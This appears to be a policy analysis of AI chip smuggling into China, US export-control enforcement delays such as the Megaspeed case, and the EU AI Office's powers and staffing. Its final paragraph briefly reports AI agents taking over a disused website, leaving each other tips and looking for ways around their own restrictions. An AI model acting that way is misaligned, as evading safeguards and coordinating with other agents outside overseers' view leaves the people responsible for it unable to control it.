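Successful smugglers leave few public records, so researchers have to estimate how many chips are smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two estimates, one based on chips that went missing from lawful channels and the other on chips on sale in China. The two should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful channel and reach a user through a sale in China.

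Epoch AI based its diversion count on public allegations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts it knew had failed. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s because many were newer, more powerful models. Two allegations account for nearly nine-tenths of the H100-equivalent total. About 141,000 H100-equivalents come from the Supermicro case and another 111,000 from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported some 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find at its sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on either allegation.

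Epoch AI then allowed for the possibility that some allegations were wrong or exaggerated. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. It also cut the total by about 20 per cent to account for inaccurate reporting.

The last step is to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and authorities had detected about 25 per cent of the diverted compute, based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which have detection rates of about 25 and 33 per cent respectively. It used a range of 10 to 80 per cent, although the upper limit is 60 per cent in a note in the same work.

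A rough calculation shows how much the total depends on that guess. Three-quarters of the Supermicro figure is about 106,000 H100-equivalents, half of the Megaspeed figure is about 55,000, and the other cases add 30,000. Subtracting a fifth leaves about 150,000. If that is 25 per cent of the true total, smugglers moved 600,000. If it is 80 per cent, they moved about 190,000, and if it is 10 per cent, 1.5 million.

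Epoch AI ran a fuller version of this calculation many times, using random values from each range. The median result was about 530,000, and 90% of results lay between 180,000 and 1.6 million. The detection rate alone could account for almost all of that spread.

The resale count multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling smuggled chips is legal there, so dealers advertise, and reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger dealers from April to July 2025, when the US had banned the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for legal sale in China. One dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of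 chips in that period.

Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without using these dealers. Epoch AI assumed that dealers handled about 82 per cent of the trade and scaled up its total to include the rest. For example, if 80 dealers sold 2,000 chips each, they would sell 160,000, and the full trade would be about 195,000. The resale count gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

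Epoch AI combined the two counts by averaging random results from each, giving more weight to the diversion count because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is about 660,000, and nine in ten results fall between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range because a high result from one count is often averaged with a lower one from the other. This is reasonable if the errors in the two counts are unrelated. But some of the chips that dealers were selling probably came from the schemes in the diversion count, and both counts rely on the same few years of reporting. The true range of uncertainty may therefore be wider than the published one.

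### How the other estimates compare

Two earlier estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covered 2024. Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from their figure and added 2025. Each number below is a median, so the yearly figures do not add up exactly to the total.

| | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
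| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in total compute than in number of chips because Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved newer models. It assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The Supermicro indictment and press reports from China support this assumption.

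Each of the three medians falls within the other estimates' ranges, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took its resale method and several assumptions from it. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the others probably did too. The CNAS range for 2024 ran from 17,000 to 772,000 chips.

### Do leaky controls still work?

Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, with a range from about a fifth to more than half. The estimated flow also tripled between 2024 and 2025, while penalties were rising. Some of these chips may have been used to train leading models. Huizenga (2026), in *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, cited a Reuters report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its latest model on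 smuggled Blackwell chips. If so, the controls have failed to achieve their purpose.

Defenders of the controls can point to the same figures. Smuggled chips came to only about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute. If they were a third of China's, then China as a whole had about 9 per cent, which is little for the world's second-largest economy. Chinese buyers also pay more because smuggling is risky. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the same money buys perhaps half to two-thirds as much compute as it would elsewhere. And many dealers sell a few hundred chips at a time, which makes it harder to build a data centre that needs tens of thousands.

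Enforcement of US export controls only partly explains why China has so little compute. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 chip again in July 2025, the Chinese government itself restricted imports of it. Epoch AI's estimate of 9 per cent understates the compute Chinese companies can use, because it leaves out the chips they rent in other countries.

It has also become harder to argue that smugglers, selling chips in the hundreds, would struggle to supply a leading developer. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro scheme alone handled tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total smuggled compute was about as much as the American developer xAI had. Whether that is enough to train a leading model depends on how many owners share it, which nobody outside China knows.

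The evidence suggests that the controls work more like a tax on Chinese AI than a ban. They have made chips scarcer and more expensive, and probably still do, but they have not stopped buyers who are willing to pay from getting them. A tax may be enough to preserve an American lead, but it would do little to keep every Chinese developer below some dangerous level of capability.

If a few huge schemes carry most of the smuggled chips, as the known cases suggest, a handful of new officers who concentrate on the largest buyers in South-East Asia could reduce smuggling substantially. But large schemes are the easiest to notice, so the undetected trade may consist of many small shipments. In that case, even 65 officers abroad would miss most of it.

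### What short staffing costs lawful exporters

The bureau that investigates smugglers also decides which companies may export. It took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, compared with 60 in 2024, even though a government shutdown closed offices for 43 days. Both averages were within the 90-day statutory benchmark.

Exporters' lawyers describe a worse year. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) links slower licensing to heavy staff turnover as well as the shutdown. Mondaq mentions a backlog, reported holds on licences within BIS, and instructions to officials not to discuss cases informally with applicants. These descriptions can be consistent with the average, which covers only applications that BIS has processed, so an application that has waited a year does not raise it until someone decides the case.

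Staff shortages explain only some of the delay. Managers decide to place holds, and BIS has also become stricter on purpose. It granted 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, whereas the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 over its term. Exporters lose sales when BIS refuses licences under this stricter policy, but those refusals are intended.

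The 2027 request would do little to speed up licensing. It includes 38 engineers and technical experts for BIS's licensing side, but they would mainly support enforcement, for example by confirming that a seized item needed a licence. In 2025 only 33 technical staff did this work for about 150 investigators. If BIS hired hundreds of agents without more engineers, the agents' requests could take time the licensing side needs for ordinary applications.

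Companies also find it harder to get advice. Powers (2026) notes in *Mind the Gap* that BIS is engaging less with industry while it emphasises enforcement, and CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that official training and outreach have slowed. BIS did answer 35,516 telephone and email enquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15 per cent more than the year before, but the increase may reflect either better service or more confusion among exporters. Either way, cutting guidance is a poor way to save staff time, because a company that misunderstands a rule creates another case for an agent who already has more than 20.

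The chip industry's larger objection is to the controls themselves. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that exports keep foreign companies dependent on American technology and pay for research that keeps the United States ahead, as Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) reports. Nvidia is not neutral, since it would earn a great deal from looser rules. Its argument still has some force as a case for changing the rules, because each chip that China cannot buy gives a Chinese manufacturer a customer, but it gives no reason to enforce the current rules badly.

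With so few officers abroad, BIS relies on sellers to know their customers. Members of Congress questioned Huang and Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, in December 2026 and came away doubting that Nvidia knew its customers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had told them Teter was in charge of export compliance, but Teter had denied it. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, thought the company's controls were probably those of a video-game chip maker. Huang says Nvidia has a team devoted to keeping its chips from smugglers, and the company has announced further safeguards.

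## How late has the United States acted on chip violations, and what did delay cost?

In June 2025, BIS agents visited Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that is the subject of the second-largest smuggling allegation in Epoch AI's count. BIS put the company on the Entity List 17 months later. The table compares that delay with others. In the last column, "staff" means that more people could probably have shortened the delay, "law" means that the rules did not clearly cover the conduct, and "policy" means that officials could have acted sooner and chose not to. The dates of the three company penalties come from the press releases in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). The causes are judgements from public evidence, because BIS does not publish the progress of its cases.

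| Conduct or rule | Dates | American response | Lag | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence supplies chip-design technology to Chinese military supercomputer developers | September 2015 to February 2021 | $95 million penalty, July 2025 | 4 years 5 months after the last violation | Staff |
| Applied Materials ships chipmaking machines to a listed company | 2021 and 2022 | $252 million penalty, February 2026 | 3 to 5 years | Staff |
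| Bosch sells sensors and software to Huawei | September 2020 to September 2024 | $36 million penalty, June 2026 | 1 year 9 months after the last sale | Staff |
| Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips | Investigation from 2024, site visit in June 2025 | Entity List, 23 November 2026 | 17 months after the visit | Policy |
| Nvidia sells the A800 and H800 in China | From late 2022 | Tighter limits, October 2023 | About 11 months | Law |
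| Nvidia sells the H20 in China | From early 2024 | Licence requirement, April 2025 | Over a year | Policy |
| Chinese companies stockpile memory chips | By August 2024 | Limits, December 2024 | At least 4 months | Policy |
| Chinese companies rent chips abroad | From 2023 or earlier | Limits, 19 November 2026 | About 3 years | Law, then policy |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Issued January 2025 | Never enforced, replaced November 2026 | 22 months | Policy |
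| Affiliates Rule | Issued September 2025 | Suspended from November 2025 until at least 10 January 2027 | 14 months so far agreed | Policy |

### Penalties that came years later

In 2020 BIS added a Chinese chipmaker, reportedly SMIC, to the Entity List. Applied Materials had been selling it ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. In 2021 and 2022 the company sent more of these machines, worth about $126 million, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China without applying for a licence. In February 2026 it agreed to pay $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. It also agreed to several audits, and the managers responsible for the shipments no longer work there.

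Slow detection explains little of this lag. Applied Materials disclosed in 2022 that federal prosecutors in Massachusetts had demanded records of its shipments to Chinese customers, so the authorities already had suspicions. They spent the next three years or more investigating and negotiating. A case against a large company with good lawyers always takes time, but the shortage of agents and engineers at BIS probably made this one slower. Officials imposed the maximum penalty, so they don't appear to have been going easy on the company.

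The delay may have weakened deterrence because even the maximum fine might barely have offset the profit from the shipments. Suppose half of the $126 million was profit. A company that faced a one-in-four chance of an immediate $252 million fine would expect to pay $63 million, which would just cancel the profit. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a four-year wait reduces that expected fine by about a third, so the shipments would be worth the risk. The audits and bad publicity add to the actual penalty, and Applied Materials may have thought its chances of getting caught were higher or lower than one in four.

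If investigators had confronted Applied Materials after the first shipments in 2021, they might have prevented the 2022 shipments. An earlier fine would not, however, have recovered machines the Chinese company had already installed.

Cadence's violations lasted longer. Its Chinese subsidiary sold design tools to a military university through an alias, and more than three years passed before Cadence froze the account. Cadence then agreed to transfer the contracts to another company closely linked to the university.

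Bosch, a German car-parts maker, reported its own violations. It had sold Huawei about $72 million of goods without a licence, and BIS fined it half that amount. Applied Materials paid double the value of its shipments, so confessing earned Bosch a much lighter penalty. The shorter lag also suggests that a confession saves investigators time, although it did not prevent Bosch's four years of unlicensed sales.

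None of these three cases involved AI chips. In AI chip cases, the government has relied heavily on prosecution, and by November 2026 it had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

### What investigators know about Megaspeed

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department later took charge of the criminal investigation. Legal 500 takes this timeline from a joint statement that the two departments issued on 16 November 2026.

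By then, news reports had revealed a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not a relative. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of working for China, which calls the accusation groundless. A week after the joint statement, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List along with six companies linked to it in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, as The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* reports.

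The main allegation is that Megaspeed sent advanced chips to China. The joint statement announced no charges and referred only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Megaspeed calls itself a "compliant and legal company" and says inspections by BIS, the Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. None of the three has publicly confirmed this. Singapore's police are still investigating.

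At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said he believed smugglers were moving the company's chips, but said Megaspeed had not diverted any (Business Today, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). Senator Elizabeth Warren told him that some of Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in a data-centre project in Shanghai (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

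Reuters has seen Megaspeed's internal records of contracts worth $13.3 billion for Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025. Some of the largest were with Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, which reproduces the Reuters story. The records do not show any hardware reaching China or identify who used the computing power. They neither prove nor rule out smuggling, and they fit a business that rented out chips in South-East Asia, which many companies believed was legal at the time. BIS listed Apex too, and Alibaba disputes the decision.

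The listing is not conclusive, because BIS can list a company with only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is acting against American security or poses a significant risk of doing so.

### Why BIS waited

The standard of proof is so low that BIS did not have to wait for the criminal case to finish, and it eventually acted before the case was over. Legal obstacles therefore do not explain the delay.

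A staff shortage might explain why five to 16 months, depending on when in 2024 the investigation began, passed before agents requested Nvidia's records. But by June 2025 the agents had the company's name, had requested its supplier's records and had interviewed its chief executive, so listing the company after that mainly required a decision.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview on 13 November 2026 that his department, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had all favoured a listing for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Associated Press, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). BIS acted ten days later.

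Senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Megaspeed on 13 October 2025. White House and intelligence officials began pressing Lutnick at about the same time, according to Axios reporting cited in IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. Anonymous sources said Lutnick resisted because a listing could worsen trade tensions with China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, reportedly told other officials the decision was Lutnick's.

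Axios also reported that Bessent confronted Lutnick over Megaspeed at the White House, which the Commerce Department denies. In its defence, the department points to the timeline, which shows that it found Megaspeed through its own monitoring, inspected the company and then passed the case to prosecutors. A person familiar with the BIS investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened. An agency may also have good reason to delay a listing that would alert a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least June 2025.

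The best evidence that policy caused the delay is how other companies were treated. BIS added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and Megaspeed's listing 13 months later. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration was holding off on listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A staff shortage would have slowed listings, but probably would not have stopped them altogether for a year. Lutnick is due to give his account to the Senate committee on 17 December 2026.

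### What the wait cost

An earlier listing might have helped even though Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. Shipping records show that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of it contained Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced. The New York Times found the records, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* summarises the newspaper's report. Nvidia says its block is still in place but has not explained the shipments.

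The Entity List applies to all the server makers and distributors that handle a company's chips, but that company's own refusal to sell does not bind them. Singapore would not have stopped the trade either, because its police do not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

Megaspeed's records include an order for 440 Blackwell systems at $1.52 billion, or about $3.5 million each. At that price, the later shipments, worth $800 million, would be roughly 230 systems. If each was a rack of 72 chips, they contained nearly 17,000 chips, equivalent to about 38,000 H100s. That is about 6 per cent of the total that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025. However, these shipments went to Malaysia, and nobody has shown that they continued to China.

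The larger sums that critics cite overstate how much got through because BIS waited after the site visit. Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's chips in all, but it may have received many of them before June 2025. Its recorded contracts come to more than three times that amount, but they include equipment that may never have arrived. If BIS had listed the company soon after the visit, it could have blocked the $800 million in shipments and any others that nobody has traced. To stop most of the $4 billion, it would probably have had to act in 2024, on much weaker evidence.

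### Chips designed to fit the limits

Megaspeed may have broken the rules, but Nvidia also sold China large numbers of chips that complied with them.

On 26 August 2022 the American government told Nvidia that its A100 and H100 chips would immediately need licences for export to China, according to Mondaq's *Recent Actions By Commerce Department Reiterates Increased Enforcement Of Export Restrictions*. That October BIS issued a general rule requiring licences for chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. TPP measures calculating speed. It is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

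By November 2022 Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with its chip-to-chip connection cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 followed in March 2023. Both did AI calculations as fast as the chips they were based on. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, to be delivered that year. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 H800s to train the model that made it famous.

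BIS closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. It also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that limit, a buyer could have combined many small chips to match one restricted chip, as Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains.

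Nvidia then designed the H20. The new rule required a licence for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just short of both tests. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported an analyst's estimate that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s in China that year, worth about $12 billion.

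The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), so the 2023 rule forced Nvidia to sell a chip that was much weaker for training models. But BIS had limited processing performance and not memory speed. The H20 has more memory than the H100 and a faster connection to it, which helps a great deal in running finished models.

Sales of the A800 and H800 were legal under the October 2022 rule, so more inspectors would not have stopped them. BIS took a year to fix the weakness in the rule that allowed them. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the revised rule included a "gray zone" for chips that met the new limits but defeated their purpose. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping these chips, and BIS could restrict them later.

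By the time the H20 went on sale, BIS was watching for chips of this kind and could have required a licence by sending Nvidia another letter. It sent one in April 2025, then allowed sales again in July. Since January 2026 it has been willing to consider sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 it restricted in August 2022. The delay over the H20 reflects policy, because the government was changing its mind about which chips China should have.

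### Buying ahead of a rule

Buyers who expect a restriction can stock up before it takes effect. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data, and Chinese companies have struggled to make it themselves. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory because they expected American limits. China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year.

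BIS imposed the limits on 2 December 2024. It gave companies until 31 December to comply for certain items, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules*. Buyers therefore had at least four months to prepare.

Chinese companies also rushed to buy chipmaking tools. Chinese customers accounted for 8 per cent of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2023 and 49 per cent a year later, while the Netherlands and the United States were tightening their controls. SEMI, an industry association, estimated that spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose by 35 per cent in 2024, to about $50 billion. Stockpiling accounts for only part of the increase. ASML was also delivering a backlog of older Chinese orders while customers elsewhere bought less, and China was building many factories for ordinary chips.

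A stockpile delays the effect of a control until the stock runs out. If a Chinese chip designer uses 100,000 memory stacks a month and buys 1.2 million before the deadline, the control does not affect its production for a year.

Much of the delay came from diplomacy. The United States spent months negotiating with allies, since its own toolmakers would otherwise lose business to Dutch and Japanese competitors. The delay may have been worthwhile, because a ban achieves little if foreign companies ignore it.

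Where American companies control the supply, BIS can avoid the problem by writing to them individually, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022, but each letter binds only the company that receives it. According to WilmerHale, the November 2026 rule on remote access expands the use of such notices and also lets BIS apply them by amending the regulations.

### Renting chips abroad

The National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as Chinese companies began renting them there. Apex alone paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in the region. According to MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell's November 2026 letter to Lutnick cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

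The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives companies from China, and some other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. The National Law Review calculates that this is 758 H100s, or five racks of Blackwell chips. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knew, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking. This moves some of the investigative work from the bureau's agents to the sellers.

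Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent those.

BIS claims its 2023 rule already covered renting when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Suppose one data centre in Malaysia rented 60 per cent of its capacity to a Chinese company and another rented 40 per cent to one. By BIS's account, the first operator would have been breaking the law for three years without any action from BIS, while the second would have done nothing wrong until November 2026. BIS has asked companies in the first position to report themselves.

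BIS had earlier advised the opposite and had supported a bill to extend its powers, which suggests that officials had real doubts about the law in 2023 and 2024. If the courts uphold the new rule, BIS could have acted years earlier under the same statute. If they reject it, BIS never had the power, and Chinese companies can go back to renting. A lack of inspectors did not cause the delay in either case.

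Renting chips does less lasting harm than smuggling them in one respect. A Chinese company loses access to rented chips when the contract ends, whereas smuggled chips keep working in China for years. But the company keeps any model it trained during the contract.

### Rules that BIS issued but did not apply

Kessler's instruction not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule came on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries, and it promised a replacement. That replacement, the remote-access rule, came 18 months later.

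One exception to the old rule's licensing requirement let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. If the $800 million of hardware that reached Megaspeed's subsidiary was about 230 Blackwell racks, it came to roughly 600 million TPP, more than 20 times that allowance. The seller would probably have had to apply for a licence, which would have alerted BIS to the shipments before they left. BIS might still have approved them, and worldwide licensing would have heavily strained its small licensing staff. But Kessler's instruction removed this check just as the agents were preparing to visit Megaspeed.

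The Affiliates Rule applied for only about six weeks. BIS issued it on 29 September 2025 to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through subsidiaries that are not on it. The rule automatically extends the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth mineral exports, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains.

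The suspension was clearly a policy choice, and the United States got something in return. It probably has little effect on sales of advanced AI chips, because exporters already need a licence to supply those to any company with a Chinese parent. It matters more for less advanced chips and for equipment. It also creates more work for BIS, which has to identify and list subsidiaries one at a time.

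The rule was due to take effect again on 10 November 2026. The day before, BIS published an extension of the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The restrictions will return after that date unless BIS acts again, but exporters may doubt the new deadline because BIS has just moved the previous one.

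## Can the EU's AI Office enforce the AI Act?

The AI Diffusion Rule went unenforced because policy changed late, whereas the European Union planned from the start to have a year without enforcement. The AI Act's grace period for providers of new general-purpose AI models ended on 2 August 2026, and the Commission may open its first formal cases within weeks.

### Duties first, powers later

The Act takes effect in stages, and the EU moved some of the dates in 2026 through a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) give the current timetable.

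| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to investigate and fine those providers, and the duty to label chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate |

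The main high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission's proposal linked the delay of these rules to concerns that technical standards and testing bodies might not be ready in time.

Leading developers replace their models every few months, which limits the effect of the extra two years for older models. The most capable models on sale today came out after August 2025, so they don't get the extra time.

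Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during the year before it had enforcement powers. But when the Commission announced the start of enforcement on 31 July 2026, it said that the panel had only recently held its first meeting, so the panel can't have done much during that year.

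Companies also had less reason to cooperate. In March 2026 an official complained that the larger providers were hesitant to share information, though some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026). The missing information included summaries of training data, which the Act already required.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can begin by demanding documents, such as a provider's technical records or its reports on a model's risks. According to Mondaq, the Office must give the legal basis and purpose of each demand, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

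If the documents are not enough, or if the scientific panel warns of a serious risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts to do the tests and require the company to give them access, including to source code.

If the Office finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the provider to obey the rules or reduce the risk. In the worst cases it can tell the provider to restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Office may talk to the company before acting. Christoph explains that if the company offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

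The Commission can also fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq, the same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a demand for information. Christoph gives a lower maximum for that, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, but Mondaq says those figures come from a different article of the Act, which covers AI systems and not models.

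For Alphabet, Google's parent, a fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover would be more than €9 billion. Companies may fear the Commission's power to restrict a model even more. A developer with an annual turnover of €40 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, could be fined at most €1.2 billion, but losing the European market would cost it €8 billion in sales every year. A restriction would also take the model away from European businesses that depend on it, so the Commission would probably use this power only in an emergency.

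The Office has weaker powers to inspect companies on site. Mondaq describes such inspections only for AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot made by the same company as its underlying model. For the models themselves, the Office relies mostly on its own tests and on records the company hands over.

### Staff and pay

At the end of July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (AP, 2026) described the people who would fill them as about to start monitoring companies, but Soares notes that the posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

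If ten companies made the most advanced models, the 72 people in the two teams would amount to about seven per company, and the new posts would raise that to 11. That might be enough for a permanent team on each developer if those people had no other work. But the Office also has to deal with dozens of smaller providers, and the Omnibus has given it the new task of supervising chatbots and other systems, including those built into the largest online platforms.

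Others have called for a much larger staff. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety teams alone needed at least 200 people. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, in a report cited by Christoph.

The Office has had trouble filling the posts it already has. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that the Office had just over 125 staff and hoped to add 35 by the end of the year. By July 2026 it had added no more than 20. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as lead scientific adviser 19 months after applications closed in December 2024.

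Pay is part of the AI Office's hiring problem. The Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn millions. Candidates also took other jobs while they waited months for an answer. Staff have to be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to hire from all 27 member countries. A larger budget would not change the citizenship rule, and it would shorten the wait only if the Commission changed how it recruits.

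The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute grew faster than the AI Office. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. It can pay more than the normal civil service rate and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two AI Office staff moved there in 2025.

The institute has no enforcement powers, however, so it can only test a model if the developer agrees. The AI Office can insist on access but has fewer people who can use it than the institute does. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament in June 2026 that most of the safety team had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That expertise suits the first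 cases well.

### National authorities

The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, and they will handle most of the enforcement when the high-risk duties begin.

Each EU country had to name its authorities under the AI Act by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that in March 2026, seven months later, the Commission's public list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority that was not listed. But at the end of July the Commission was still reminding governments to appoint authorities and give them enough resources.

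Because the high-risk rules were postponed, these countries have until December 2027 to catch up. They have less excuse for being unprepared to enforce the bans on the most harmful uses of AI and the labelling rules, which already apply. If a small company in a country without a working authority sells a banned system, there may be nobody to investigate it, even if the AI Office does its own job well.

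### The first months

The incidents that led to the first cases began before the Office had its powers. From 11 May to 2 July 2026, AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, took over DseWiki, a disused German website for software developers. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and left each other results and tips on the site. Some looked for ways around their own restrictions. Four outside researchers later counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

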